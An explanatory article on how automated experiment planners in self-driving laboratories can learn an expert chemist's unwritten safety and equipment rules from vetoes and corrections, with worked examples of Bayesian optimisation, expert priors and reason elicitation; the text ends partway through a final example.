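# Learning Unstated Experimental Constraints from Expert Vetoes and Corrections

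## How an automated planner picks experiments and what it is never told

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and automated equipment carries it out. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, alloys, thin films and reaction conditions. The software, called the planner, works from a written goal such as a high yield. The people who run the laboratory also follow rules that nobody wrote down for the planner, such as how full a vessel may be, which pump clogs, and which solvent must stay away from heat. When one of these experts refuses or changes a proposed experiment, that decision provides information about such a rule. A planner that could infer the rule would stop proposing experiments that break it.

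*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a false sentence from a language model, which is undesirable, with a wrong command to a laboratory, which can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

### The loop

In an invented example, a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction that she runs in small sealed vials. The planner can set the temperature (25 to 150 °C), the fill level (10 to 90% of the vial) and the duration (1 to 24 hours). The chemist also has an unwritten rule that no vial more than 60% full goes above 110 °C, because it may burst.

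A proposal is an experiment that the planner has suggested but nobody has run, with all its settings specified, such as 140 °C, 75% full, 6 hours. A campaign is a series of experiments towards one goal on one set-up. Most planners in this field run a campaign by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings when each trial is expensive and nobody has a formula for the result. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) breaks it into six steps. The laboratory collects a few initial results. The planner fits a surrogate model to them, a statistical model that predicts the results of experiments not yet run and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then scores the possible next experiments with an acquisition function and proposes the one with the highest score. The laboratory runs that experiment, adds the result to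 the data, and the planner fits the model again. The loop stops when the results no longer improve or reach a target.

Campaigns of this kind involve few experiments. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe one that tuned four settings for growing carbon nanotubes and found fast-growth conditions within about 100 experiments, and another that reached high-quality films of strontium titanate after 44 growth runs. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single round in materials work can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. An expert who reviews every proposal therefore gets a few dozen chances to veto one, perhaps a hundred, and most proposals will probably be fine.

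### One step in numbers

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, with the property that the function's values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients define it: a mean function m, which gives the result to expect before any data arrive, and a kernel k, which fixes how strongly the results at two settings x and x′ go together. A common kernel for a single variable is

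k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the size of the variation to expect and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which results stay similar. Once the laboratory has results y at some settings X, the prediction at a new setting x is again normal, with mean and variance

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ (y − m(X))

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

Here K holds the kernel values between the settings already tried, I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The first formula pulls the prediction towards nearby results. The second reduces the uncertainty near settings already tried and barely changes it far from them.

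An acquisition function combines the predicted result, μ(x), and its uncertainty, σ(x), into one score. The simplest is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x), which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Yu and colleagues use β = 2 in their sample code, and the nanotube campaign used a score of the same type.

Now hold the fill level at 75% and the duration at 6 hours, so that only the temperature varies. Suppose m is a yield of 50%, s is 20 percentage points, ℓ is 30 °C and the noise is negligible. The chemist has run two vials, one at 60 °C that gave 40% and one at 100 °C that gave 65%. The formulas then give:

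| Temperature | Predicted yield μ | Uncertainty σ | Score μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 52.8% | 6.0 | about 65 |
| 110 °C | 66.9% | 5.7 | about 78 |
| 140 °C | 58.9% | 18.0 | about 95 |

If the planner searches in steps of 10 °C, 140 °C has the highest score, so it proposes a vial three-quarters full at 140 °C, which the chemist would never run. With β set to zero, the planner would have picked 110 °C, which her rule just allows. The uncertainty bonus made the proposal break her rule. This can be expected in general, because the bonus is largest where there are no data, and one reason a region has no data is that experienced people have avoided it.

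The theory behind the method does not stop the planner from proposing experiments that the expert will refuse. Yu and colleagues give the standard guarantee that, under certain assumptions about the unknown function, the average shortfall from the best possible result tends to zero as the number of experiments grows. This guarantee covers only yield, and it applies to a version of the score whose exploration weight rises slowly with each round. A region that the expert always refuses produces no measurements, so much of its uncertainty remains, and the rising weight must eventually push its score above the rest.

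### Where the expert comes in

A human reviewer fits naturally between the proposal and the run. The expert can approve the proposal, reject it (a veto), or edit it and run the edited version (a correction). In Yu and colleagues' version of the loop, the expert looks at several high-scoring candidates, then selects one or rejects them all and suggests an alternative. They note that a team can ask for this review in every round or only when the model is very uncertain. They include a human because expert intuition is "often tacit, context-dependent, or difficult to formalise mathematically".

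That version of the loop records only the experiment that somebody runs and its result, not the rejected candidates. The sample code also doesn't let a user refuse all five candidates it prints, because it accepts only the number of one of them.

In the vial example, suppose the chemist vetoes 140 °C, runs 110 °C at the same fill level instead and gets 67%. After the planner refits its model, the two highest scores on the grid are about 87 at 150 °C and about 83 at 140 °C, so it next proposes 150 °C, hotter than the temperature she just vetoed. She will have to veto again, and nothing in the loop prevents a third time. To learn from her decisions, the planner needs at least a label for each proposal, a record of whether she answered "accept" or "reject".

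Some laboratories have people approve limits in advance and let software choose individual experiments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose which wells of a reaction plate to measure on a chemical analyser and ranked the reaction conditions. Humans designed and prepared the plate and approved the limits of the campaign. According to the paper, the system's checks "control which actions reach the instrument, not whether a proposed experiment is hazardous". That was reasonable because people had already prepared every reaction, a safeguard that is missing when a planner sets its own temperatures and fill levels.

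### Objectives, preferences and constraints

Wakabayashi and Otsuka remark that Bayesian optimisation can only optimise the quantity it is given, and that defining this quantity sometimes matters more than the choice of algorithm. But not all of an expert's knowledge takes the form of a quantity to maximise.

An objective is a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as yield. Objectives can be traded off against each other, so a small loss of yield may be worth a large saving in time. A preference ranks one experiment above another. In the trials in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), human participants looked at several alternatives for running a bioprocess or designing a reactor, with predictions for each, and selected the most promising. Their choice is evidence about which alternative they expected to do best, but it does not mean that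 the others were forbidden.

A constraint, such as the vial rule, is a condition that an experiment must meet whatever its expected result. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the main kinds in a physical laboratory: limits of the chemistry and the equipment, such as a liquid too viscous for the pipetting system; safety and compliance rules, which may prohibit certain compositions or procedures; and budgets of material, time and instrument access. They want constraints treated as part of the decision problem from the start, and their laboratory design includes optional human input for editing them.

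A preference and a constraint can look identical when written down. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) lets experts mark out a box of promising settings, for instance a first variable between 0.1 and 0.7 and a second between 0.5 and 0.9. The box only determines which pairs of candidates the experts compare, which is meant to spare them a large labelling job, and the optimiser can still search outside it. A planner that treated such a box as a constraint would needlessly give up most of its search space. If it treated the vial rule as a mild preference against hot full vials, a high enough predicted yield would outweigh the danger.

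### Known and hidden constraints

Planners already handle constraints that somebody has written down, such as the vial planner's three ranges. Yu and colleagues give an alloy example in which the shares of five metals must add up to 100% and each must lie between 5 and 35%. They rewrite the variables so that the software cannot represent a mixture that breaks these rules. More generally, Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend removing anything that breaks a known hard limit before computing any scores.

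A constraint is harder to handle when the planner discovers it only by violating it. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) studies planners for experiments that can fail, for example because a synthesis does not work or a product is too unstable to measure. It describes the constraints behind such failures with four terms from *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015): nonquantifiable, unrelaxable, simulation and hidden. Each term has an opposite, and the vial rule can fit either the term or its opposite depending on whose point of view one takes.

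| Distinction | What it asks | Vial rule for the chemist | Vial rule for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable or nonquantifiable | Is there a measure of how far a setting is from the limit, or only yes or no? | Quantifiable: 140 °C is 30 °C too hot for a full vial | Nonquantifiable: a veto is a bare no |
| Relaxable or unrelaxable | Does an experiment that breaks the constraint still give a meaningful result? | Relaxable, if the vial survives | Unrelaxable in effect: after a veto there is no result |
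| A priori or simulation | Can one check the constraint without a costly trial? | A priori: she reads the settings | Neither quite: it must ask her |
| Known or hidden | Does the problem statement contain the constraint? | Known to her, though unwritten | Hidden |

Le Digabel and Wild define a hidden constraint, the last row of the table, as one "not explicitly known to the solver", meaning the optimisation software. Hickman and colleagues write "researcher" in place of "solver". Both definitions cover a failed synthesis, because neither the researcher nor the software knew the constraint. Only Le Digabel and Wild's covers an unstated rule, which the researcher knows but the software doesn't. They also list "unspecified" and "forgotten" as other names for hidden constraints, and point out that a constraint's class depends on the information the problem's designer supplies. If the chemist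 typed her rule in, it would move to the easy end of the table.

The vial rule does not fully fit their scheme. They argue that a hidden constraint cannot be relaxable, because nobody could detect a violation if every run gave a meaningful result. *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (2026) shows that an optimiser can use measurements taken outside a relaxable limit to get back within it. But an overfull vial at 140 °C may well survive and give an excellent yield. The data would then show a success, the planner would propose similar runs, and only the expert's refusal would indicate that anything was wrong.

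The failure-based methods also differ from the vial example in how serious a failure is. Hickman and colleagues assume that breaking a constraint is inconvenient rather than catastrophic, so their planner can learn from its failures. In the vial example, learning from a failure would mean bursting a vial, which is not acceptable. A veto supplies the same yes-or-no label without the accident, so the classifiers that Hickman and colleagues train on failed experiments could in principle train on vetoes too.

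The planner still has to interpret the label correctly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that a missing measurement after a failed preparation does not necessarily mean the design is infeasible, and that treating it as if it does teaches the software the wrong boundary. Vetoes carry the same risk, because the chemist may refuse a feasible experiment when the oven is busy until Thursday.

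### Two questions about any learned rule

The forbidden block covers the top 40 of 125 degrees and the top 30 of 80 percentage points of fill, which is 12% of the planner's range. About one in eight random proposals would land in it, but the planner doesn't choose its proposals at random. Each veto shows only that one point lies inside the block, not where the edges are.

The other question is whether the planner has found the expert's rule. After a single veto at 140 °C, 75% full and 6 hours, "nothing above 130 °C" explains the evidence as well as the true rule does. So does "no vial more than 70% full above 120 °C", since the vials she has run at 75% full were all cooler than that. A planner that settled on the 130 °C limit would allow a vial 80% full at 120 °C, which could burst (a false permission). It would also forbid a vial 30% full at 140 °C, which is safe and might give the best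 yield of all (a false prohibition). More vetoes of similarly hot, full vials would do little to distinguish these rules. Even a planner that recovered both numbers exactly might still miss the reason for them. The chemist fears pressure, and with a more volatile solvent her own limit would be lower than 110 °C.

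## Recording known rules and expert beliefs before the campaign starts

If the chemist had entered her rule before the first run, the planner would not have had to infer it. Any veto used to convey something she could have written down is wasted. She also has a hunch about where the yield will be high. The software has to store it separately from firm rules like the vial rule, because only the hunch should be revised when the results contradict it.

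### Hard rules

Three years before *Anubis*, Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) added hard constraints, rules that the software may never break, to a planner called Gryffin (*Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*). Most planners at the time accepted only a fixed range for each setting, which cannot express many laboratory rules. For example, the highest usable temperature depends on the solvent, because water boils at 100 °C and tetrahydrofuran at 66 °C. Gryffin's users instead write a short function that takes a proposed experiment and returns "allowed" or "forbidden". For the vials, the function would return "forbidden" whenever the fill level is above 60% and the temperature is above 110 °C.

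The planner applies this function while it searches for the experiment with the best score. It draws settings at random, discards the forbidden ones and improves the rest in small steps, stopping as soon as a step would leave the allowed region. A second version combines old candidates into new ones and moves any forbidden ones back to the edge of the allowed region. Because it therefore tries many settings near the edge, a coded limit should already include whatever margin the expert wants. If the chemist doesn't want full vials at 109 °C all week, she should enter a limit lower than 110 °C.

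Hickman and colleagues tested the planner, Gryffin, on a simulated flow reactor in which two pumps mix the ingredients. Each pump can deliver 0 to 200 microlitres a minute. The total must stay between 10 and 310, and neither flow may exceed twice the other. These limits exclude about 60% of the possible pairs of flow rates. An expert would have had to veto that share of random proposals from a planner given only the two pump ranges, although the missing rules take only a minute to type. In the simulation, Gryffin's proposals met every constraint, and it found low-cost, high-yield conditions faster than the methods it was compared with. The approach becomes slow when less than about 1% of the search space is allowed, because the planner then discards nearly everything it draws.

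A hard rule prevents the experiments that could show it is wrong, so its source matters. In another test, the same team searched 1,408 candidate battery molecules after excluding 449 that a separate model judged hard to make, which left 959. If that model was wrong about some of the excluded molecules, the search could not reveal the mistake. The team also mentions that a researcher might forbid combinations expected to give poor yields, but that seems a poor use of a hard rule. The function should cover danger and breakage, while expectations about yield should be recorded in a form that results can overturn. The chemist should also record a few settings that she knows to be safe, since some methods, such as SafeOpt, can only search outwards from safe starting points.

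### Beliefs about where good experiments lie

An expert prior about yield is a probability distribution over the settings, high where the expert thinks the best experiment is likely to be. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, give a simple way to use one. They developed it for tuning machine-learning software, but it works with most common acquisition functions. At experiment number n, the planner picks the setting x with the highest value of

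α(x) · π(x)^(β/n)

where α(x) is the ordinary acquisition score, π(x) is the expert's prior and β is a number that expresses confidence in the prior. As n grows the exponent shrinks towards zero, and anything raised to the power zero is 1, so the prior gradually stops mattering. The reason for this decay is that the surrogate model improves with every result while the prior stays as it was.

This example uses the vial that is 75% full and the same two results as before (40% yield at 60 °C and 65% at 100 °C). The acquisition score is now expected improvement, the average amount by which a run should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. The chemist expects the best yield near 100 °C and expresses this as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 °C. The weights in the table are relative to the peak of that distribution.

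| Temperature | Expected improvement (points) | Prior weight | Score, exponent 1 | Score, exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 °C | 3.4 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 120 °C | 4.9 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 130 °C | 5.0 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 140 °C | 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Without the prior the planner proposes 130 °C. With the full prior it proposes 110 °C, which happens to respect the vial rule. Once the exponent has fallen to 0.1 it proposes 120 °C, which breaks it. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of experiments, so in a campaign of 100 the exponent is 1 at the tenth experiment and 0.1 at the last. (A real campaign would have gathered more results by then. The table keeps the same two in order to isolate the decay.)

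A confident prior in the wrong place wastes experiments. For expected improvement, Hvarfner and colleagues prove a limit on the damage: after n experiments, the worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is at most C times what it would be without the prior, where

C = (largest value of π / smallest value of π)^(β/n)

If the expert's favourite setting has 1,000 times the prior density of the least favourite and β is 10, then C is 1,000 at the tenth experiment, about 4 at the fiftieth and 2 at the hundredth. The guarantee is therefore very weak early on, when a small campaign runs most of its experiments. Their tests are more encouraging. They placed a narrow prior on the worst region of each of three test problems, and the planner caught up with a standard one within 100 experiments. A larger β gave better results with good priors but slower recovery from bad ones.

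Many chemists would find it odd to be asked for a distribution because they tend to think in ranges. *HypBO* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) lets them state ranges directly. Each hypothesis is a box of promising settings, and several people can supply boxes that contradict each other. The planner fits a small surrogate model inside each box and runs the most promising experiment from any of them. After two such runs in a row without improvement, it searches the whole space, and after five more without improvement, it returns to the boxes. A bad box therefore wastes a few runs at a time. This is a simple way to adjust trust in an expert based on the data. Other methods estimate that trust explicitly.

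Cissé and colleagues tried this on a simulation built from 1,119 real experiments, in which a mixture of up to ten materials produces hydrogen under light. One set of hypotheses reconstructed what the original team could have known before it started. It allowed small amounts of three dyes, on the reasoning that a little dye might help and a lot would hurt. All three dyes actually reduced hydrogen production at every concentration, but these partly wrong beliefs still sped up the search somewhat. A set deliberately aimed at the worst part of the space made the search slower than having no hypotheses, though the planner abandoned that set and recovered much of the loss. If the team had coded its beliefs as hard rules, the mistaken ones would have stayed in force for the whole campaign.

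### A starting probability that a region is forbidden

The decay that lets πBO recover from a bad guess about yield makes its prior unsuitable for safety rules, because the rule would fade on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone had learned more about bursting vials. If the chemist gave the forbidden block, the hot and full vials, a thousandth of the prior weight of everything else, then with β at 10, πBO would divide the scores in that block by 1,000 at the tenth experiment but only by 2 at the hundredth, the same factors as in the guarantee above.

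Decaying a prior about yield makes sense because every run measures yield. But forty successful runs at 90 °C are no evidence that a full vial survives 140 °C. A belief about a constraint should change only when someone supplies evidence about that constraint, and a confirmed hard rule should change only when the expert withdraws it.

The planner can record a suspicion that falls short of a hard rule as a starting probability that the expert will reject a proposal from a given region. The standard way to represent uncertainty about this probability is a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and mean a / (a + b). After r rejections and s acceptances, the parameters become a + r and b + s, so a and b act like counts of earlier rejections and acceptances.

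Suppose a colleague sets up the planner while the chemist is away. He doesn't know her rule and guesses that she would refuse a quarter of proposals above 110 °C. He could hold that guess weakly, as Beta(1, 3), or strongly, as Beta(10, 30). The chemist then comes back, rejects three proposals above 110 °C and accepts one.

| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | Beta(1, 3), mean 25% | Beta(10, 30), mean 25% |
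| After 3 rejections and 1 acceptance | Beta(4, 4), mean 50% | Beta(13, 31), mean 30% |
| Straight rejections needed to reach 50% from the start | 2 | 20 |

The two priors start from the same guess but change at very different rates as vetoes come in. With the strong prior, the chemist would have to veto 20 hot proposals in a row before the planner estimated a 50% chance of a veto, which could use up most of her reviews in a short campaign. A strong prior in the other direction causes a problem that is harder to notice. If the colleague had been nearly certain that the chemist would refuse everything hot, the planner would propose nothing hot, so she would have nothing to accept and the mistaken prohibition would never be corrected. The planner can avoid this by asking her about a hot setting without offering to run it, which is safe, unlike lowering the threshold for real proposals.

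The example has a worse flaw than the choice of numbers, which is that it uses one estimate for every vial above 110 °C. The three vials she rejected were more than 60% full, and the one she accepted was 30% full. If proposals were spread evenly over the space above 110 °C, she would reject 37.5% of them, and the estimate would settle at that figure even with many more answers. No cut-off on a single estimate can separate the dangerous vials from the safe ones. A planner that allows anything below 50% would allow both kinds, and one that forbids anything above 20% would forbid both. Splitting the region at 60% full helps immediately. If each part starts from the weak prior, the estimate becomes 57% for the fuller vials and 20% for the others. However, the colleague would have to know where to split, which is most of the rule he was missing.

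### Questioning the expert

Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, criticise earlier papers on priors for Bayesian optimisation for not properly discussing how to obtain one. Statisticians have worked on this since the 1960s under the name prior elicitation, which means questioning an expert in a structured way and turning the answers into probability distributions. Usually an analyst asks the questions and does the mathematics. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, review the field and say that few people use prior elicitation in practice. They attribute this to methods that work only for particular models, tools that do not connect to common modelling software, and a shortage of convincing success stories.

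*elicito* (2025), which presents a software package for eliciting priors, notes that what experts know often relates only indirectly to the quantities in the model. The chemist has no opinion about a and b, but she can say how many out of 20 vials, 75% full at 130 °C, she would refuse to run, which gives the prior mean. The number of contrary cases it would take to change her mind gives a rough idea of a + b. *elicito* describes a last stage in which the analyst checks the resulting prior with the expert. Here the analyst might tell the chemist that the planner would keep proposing hot vials until she had vetoed 20 of them, and ask whether she meant that.

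There are several established ways to ask an expert about a quantity such as the temperature at which a full vial becomes unsafe. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a review of medical studies, found that in most of them experts gave a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a most likely value. Another way is to fix the ranges in advance and ask for the probability of each. In the "chip-and-bin" version, the expert distributes chips over the ranges, so a chemist might put six chips on 110 to 120 °C and two on each neighboring range.

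People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one. Huang and colleagues used this in an experiment in which eight students studied a plot of a mathematical function for two minutes and then answered 25 questions about which of two points was higher. The software chose the pairs whose answers would be most informative. On average, the students were right 70 to 76.5% of the time, depending on the function, and their answers clearly sped up the search. With a simulated expert who was right only half the time, the search was slower than with no expert.

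Huang and colleagues note that comparisons reveal the order of the points but not their values. This limitation matters more for constraints than for yield. The chemist could rank a hundred vials from least to most worrying without showing where she would refuse to go further. Finding that cutoff requires asking her to accept or reject proposals, and she can judge a few invented ones before the campaign in only minutes.

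The best-documented fault in experts' answers is overconfidence, meaning that the ranges they give are too narrow. In a survey reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside, and non-experts did worse. One easy remedy is to ask for 80% ranges, as *Health Opportunity Costs* did, because ranges at that level typically show less overconfidence. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks to ecosystem services in New Zealand bays* compared estimates from before and after a workshop and found that meeting other experts can also reduce overconfidence. If several chemists are available, the analyst should collect a range from each. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point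 Forecasts* reports that adding experts makes a pooled estimate worse when each gives a single number, but better when they give probabilities.

These findings concern facts about the world rather than the chemist's own rule. She probably knows quite well what she would refuse, but she may know much less well at what temperature a vial bursts. An overconfident estimate of that temperature could put a coded limit too high. Widening her range a little and using its cautious end is a better basis for a hard limit than her best guess.

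### Language models as a source of rules

Much of what the record should contain is public knowledge, such as boiling points and which reagents must not be mixed, so a language model could plausibly draft that part. The evidence on this is indirect. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested a related skill, whether language models can choose experiments. In the main test, the model had to find genes whose removal changes a cell's behaviour in a particular way. In each of five rounds, it picked 128 genes from more than 18,000, with the earlier results in its prompt.

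To test whether the models used those results, the researchers shuffled them so that each gene appeared with the wrong outcome. Shuffling made almost no difference. On one dataset with 654 genes to find, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones, and two small open models showed no consistent benefit from true results either. The researchers also compared the small models with two classical methods on five datasets, and at least one classical method found more genes in nine of the ten comparisons. Claude did better than the small models. On three of the five datasets, it found more genes than either classical method had in those comparisons. It did about as well on those three with shuffled results, so its advantage came from what it had learned in training.

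If this carries over to laboratory rules, a language model would be useful before the campaign, when only general knowledge is available, but a poor choice for learning from vetoes during it. That is far from certain, because the models date from 2024 and 2025, newer ones may use feedback much better, and Gupta and colleagues scored successful experiments rather than hazards. Even a model with a perfect score on a general laboratory safety exam would lack local facts, such as which pump clogs or how thick the current batch of vials is, and unstated rules often depend on such facts.

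The chemist can still have a model draft a list of rules and then confirm or strike out each one, which is quicker than writing the list from scratch. Until she has reviewed the list, the planner can hold back any experiment that breaks a drafted rule, though it may miss a good yield for a while. It should ignore any model output that labels an experiment safe.

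## Finding out why an expert rejected an experiment

A bare "reject" could mean that a vial may burst or that the oven is in use that afternoon. A planner that treats the second reason like the first will keep avoiding experiments that the chemist would run the next day. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a similar problem with single scores in automated laboratories. A badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower the score, so nobody can tell from the score whether to fix the choice or the execution.

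### What a veto can mean

| Reason | Example with the vials | What the planner should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A full vial at 140 °C may burst | Add a constraint and keep it until the expert withdraws it |
| Equipment | The oven cannot hold 150 °C for a whole day | Add a constraint for as long as this oven is in use |
| Poor expected result | She thinks the product decomposes above 120 °C | Change the expert prior on yield, which results can overturn |
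| Waste of material | The run would use up a costly catalyst | Record a cost or a budget |
| Strategy or schedule | The oven is busy until Thursday | Hold the proposal until a stated date |
| Unfamiliarity | Nobody in the group has tried a 1-hour run | Offer a milder step in the same direction, or more information |
| Distrust of the planner | The last three proposals were absurd | Conclude nothing about the settings |

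Whatever the reason, the vetoed experiment does not run. The reason matters for what the planner concludes about all the other experiments.

Hazards and equipment limits should become constraints on the settings. Chen and colleagues also count budgets of material and time as constraints, but a budget limits the total used in a campaign and doesn't rule out any particular temperature. An expected poor yield is the easiest reason to mistake for a constraint, because the chemist's objection looks like a firm "no".

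Some reasons depend on things that are not among the planner's settings. Suppose the chemist refuses an 18-hour run because it would be unsafe to leave it going overnight with nobody in the building. She might accept the same run if a colleague were on a night shift. A planner that has only temperature, fill level and duration would probably learn "no long runs", which is too strict. To learn the actual rule, it also needs a record of whether someone will be present.

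Unfamiliarity and distrust are harder to recognise, partly because people don't like to give them as reasons. An unfamiliar experiment may well be dangerous in a way nobody has thought through, so the chemist is right to hesitate, but her hesitation is weak evidence about where the danger lies. Distrust should show up in the timing of the vetoes. If she starts refusing ordinary proposals after a run of silly ones, the settings are probably not the main reason.

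### Working out the reason from further answers

Suppose the chemist rejects an experiment that would heat an 80% full vial at 130 °C for 18 hours, and gives no reason. Her colleagues think of three possible reasons: the vial may burst (probability 0.5), the run would be unattended overnight (0.3), or she expects a poor yield at 130 °C (0.2). The planner then proposes the same experiment for 4 hours, and she rejects that as well.

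To update the probability of each reason with Bayes' rule, we multiply its old probability by the chance that she would reject the 4-hour run if that reason were the true one, then rescale the products to sum to 1. If she fears bursting, a shorter run hardly helps, so the chance of rejection is 0.95. If she objects to unattended runs, the chance is only 0.05, because 4 hours fits into a working day. If she expects a poor yield, she would probably still refuse, but less heating might save some of the product, so the chance is 0.7.

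| Reason | Before | Chance of rejecting the 4-hour run | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| Unattended run | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Poor yield | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.22 |

The products add up to 0.63, and dividing each by 0.63 gives the last column. After the second veto, the unattended run is almost ruled out as the explanation for both refusals. She may still have a rule against overnight runs, and the 18-hour proposal may have broken both that rule and another.

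Bursting and poor yield remain as possible reasons for the rejection, so a good next question is one that the chemist would answer differently depending on which is true. We could ask about a vial at 130 °C for 4 hours but only 40% full, because a low fill removes most of the danger and should do little for the yield. The chance that she rejects it is about 0.05 if her reason was bursting or the unattended run, and about 0.7 if it was poor yield.

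| Reason | Before | If she accepts 40% full | If she rejects 40% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Unattended run | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Poor yield | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

She will probably accept, with a chance of about 81%. The laboratory can then run the vial and measure the yield, which also tests whether 130 °C is as bad for the product as she might have thought. A 90% full vial would have been a worse proposal, because nobody should run it and her almost certain rejection would have raised the probability that bursting was her concern only to about 0.82.

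The chemist's answers can't raise the probability of a reason that isn't on the list. If she refused both vials because the caps in this batch leak when hot, the calculation would never reveal it. Reserving some probability for "something else" allows for such reasons. Suppose "something else" starts at 10% and, if it is true, she is equally likely to accept or reject an experiment whatever the settings. The same two vetoes and one acceptance still bring the probability that bursting is her reason to 84%, while "something else" falls to 5%. If the probability of "something else" grows instead, someone should talk to her.

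Sometimes no run the planner can offer would reveal the expert's reason. For example, if the sampling needle only reaches the liquid in vials at least 80% full, the planner cannot offer a run at 40%. Lowering the temperature would remove both the danger and the threat to the yield, so her answer would not show which one she objected to. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* treats diagnosis as an action that uses resources and carries risk, and gives a condition under which no feasible experiment can tell two mechanisms apart. When an expert is present, the planner can ask her for the reason instead.

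### Ways of asking for a reason

The quickest way to find out is to offer the expert a menu of fixed codes, one for each kind of reason in the first table. Choosing a code takes a second or two, and the answers are easy to count. For the vial at 130 °C, the chemist would pick "hazard", which indicates to the planner that a constraint exists but not which settings it involves. The menu needs a "not sure" option so that a hesitant chemist doesn't have to invent a reason.

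A second click lets her mark the settings she objects to, here temperature and fill level but not duration. Researchers have studied this kind of marking mostly on text. In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) let people who sort documents by topic also highlight the words that indicate the topic. In their analysis, the number of labelled documents needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant themes, but only with the logarithm of the total number of themes. In simulations on six document collections, marked words helped most when there were few labels. A laboratory campaign with a few dozen vetoes is close to that case.

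They also tried it with five people, who labelled 50 newsgroup messages on five topics. For four of the topics, the words people marked were better evidence of the topic than the words they left unmarked. In messages about politics in the Middle East, for instance, a marked word pointed to the right topic 98% of the time on average, against 74% for an unmarked one. The exception was items for sale. Some annotators confused this topic with cars and computer graphics, and when they chose the wrong label, they also marked the wrong words.

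A mark can also be ambiguous, so it narrows the possible reasons for a rejection but may not identify the actual one. In Poulis and Dasgupta's example, someone who highlights "filibuster" in a political document may mean that one rare word or the whole subject of parliamentary procedure. Similarly, a chemist who marks "temperature" might be thinking of pressure in the vial, decomposition of the product or the limits of the oven.

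Asking for the smallest change that would make the run acceptable gives the planner numbers. The chemist might answer that she would run the vial at 130 °C if it were 60% full, or at 80% full if the temperature were 110 °C. Those two answers are her whole rule, but if the planner asks for only one change, she will give whichever is more convenient and leave out the other limit. "Smallest" is also not well defined, because there is no natural way to compare 20 °C with 20 percentage points of fill. It is better to ask, for each setting she has marked, what change to that setting alone would make the run acceptable. The planner still needs the code to identify the kind of limit, because a chemist who only expects a poor yield can name a better temperature too.

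Of these methods, only free text lets the expert express something outside the planner's list of settings, such as "it's the pressure, and I'd go lower with a more volatile solvent", but a person or program has to interpret it.

The wording of the question may matter as much as the format of the answer. Chemistry World asked Chris Lipinski, who devised a well-known rule of thumb for drug-like molecules, about chemists who disagree over which molecules to pursue. He suggested asking two questions instead of one, first whether the chemist sees any possible concern and then, if she does, whether she is optimistic about fixing it. He said that chemists then agree much better, though the article gives no data. The split looks useful for vetoes regardless, because the first answer concerns the hazard and the second partly reflects how much effort she is willing to put in.

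### What a reason saves in labels

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) analyses mathematically how much a learner gains when a teacher explains its mistakes. For each new case, the software predicts a label and shows a similar earlier case that has that label. The teacher responds only if the prediction is wrong, by giving the correct label and naming one feature that the new case has and the earlier one lacks. In the paper's example, the software classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. The feature only has to separate the kind of fish that includes seahorses from the kind of mammal that includes horses, so it doesn't matter that some mammals also live in water.

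The method can recover the vial rule in two steps. Say the software starts with one accepted vial, at 100 °C and 75% full, and predicts that the chemist will accept everything.

1. It predicts that she will accept 130 °C, 80% full, because she accepted the first vial. She rejects it and names the difference: above 110 °C. The rule becomes "reject anything above 110 °C".
2. It predicts that she will reject 130 °C, 40% full, because she rejected the last one. She accepts it and names the difference: no more than 60% full. The rule becomes "reject anything above 110 °C that is more than 60% full".

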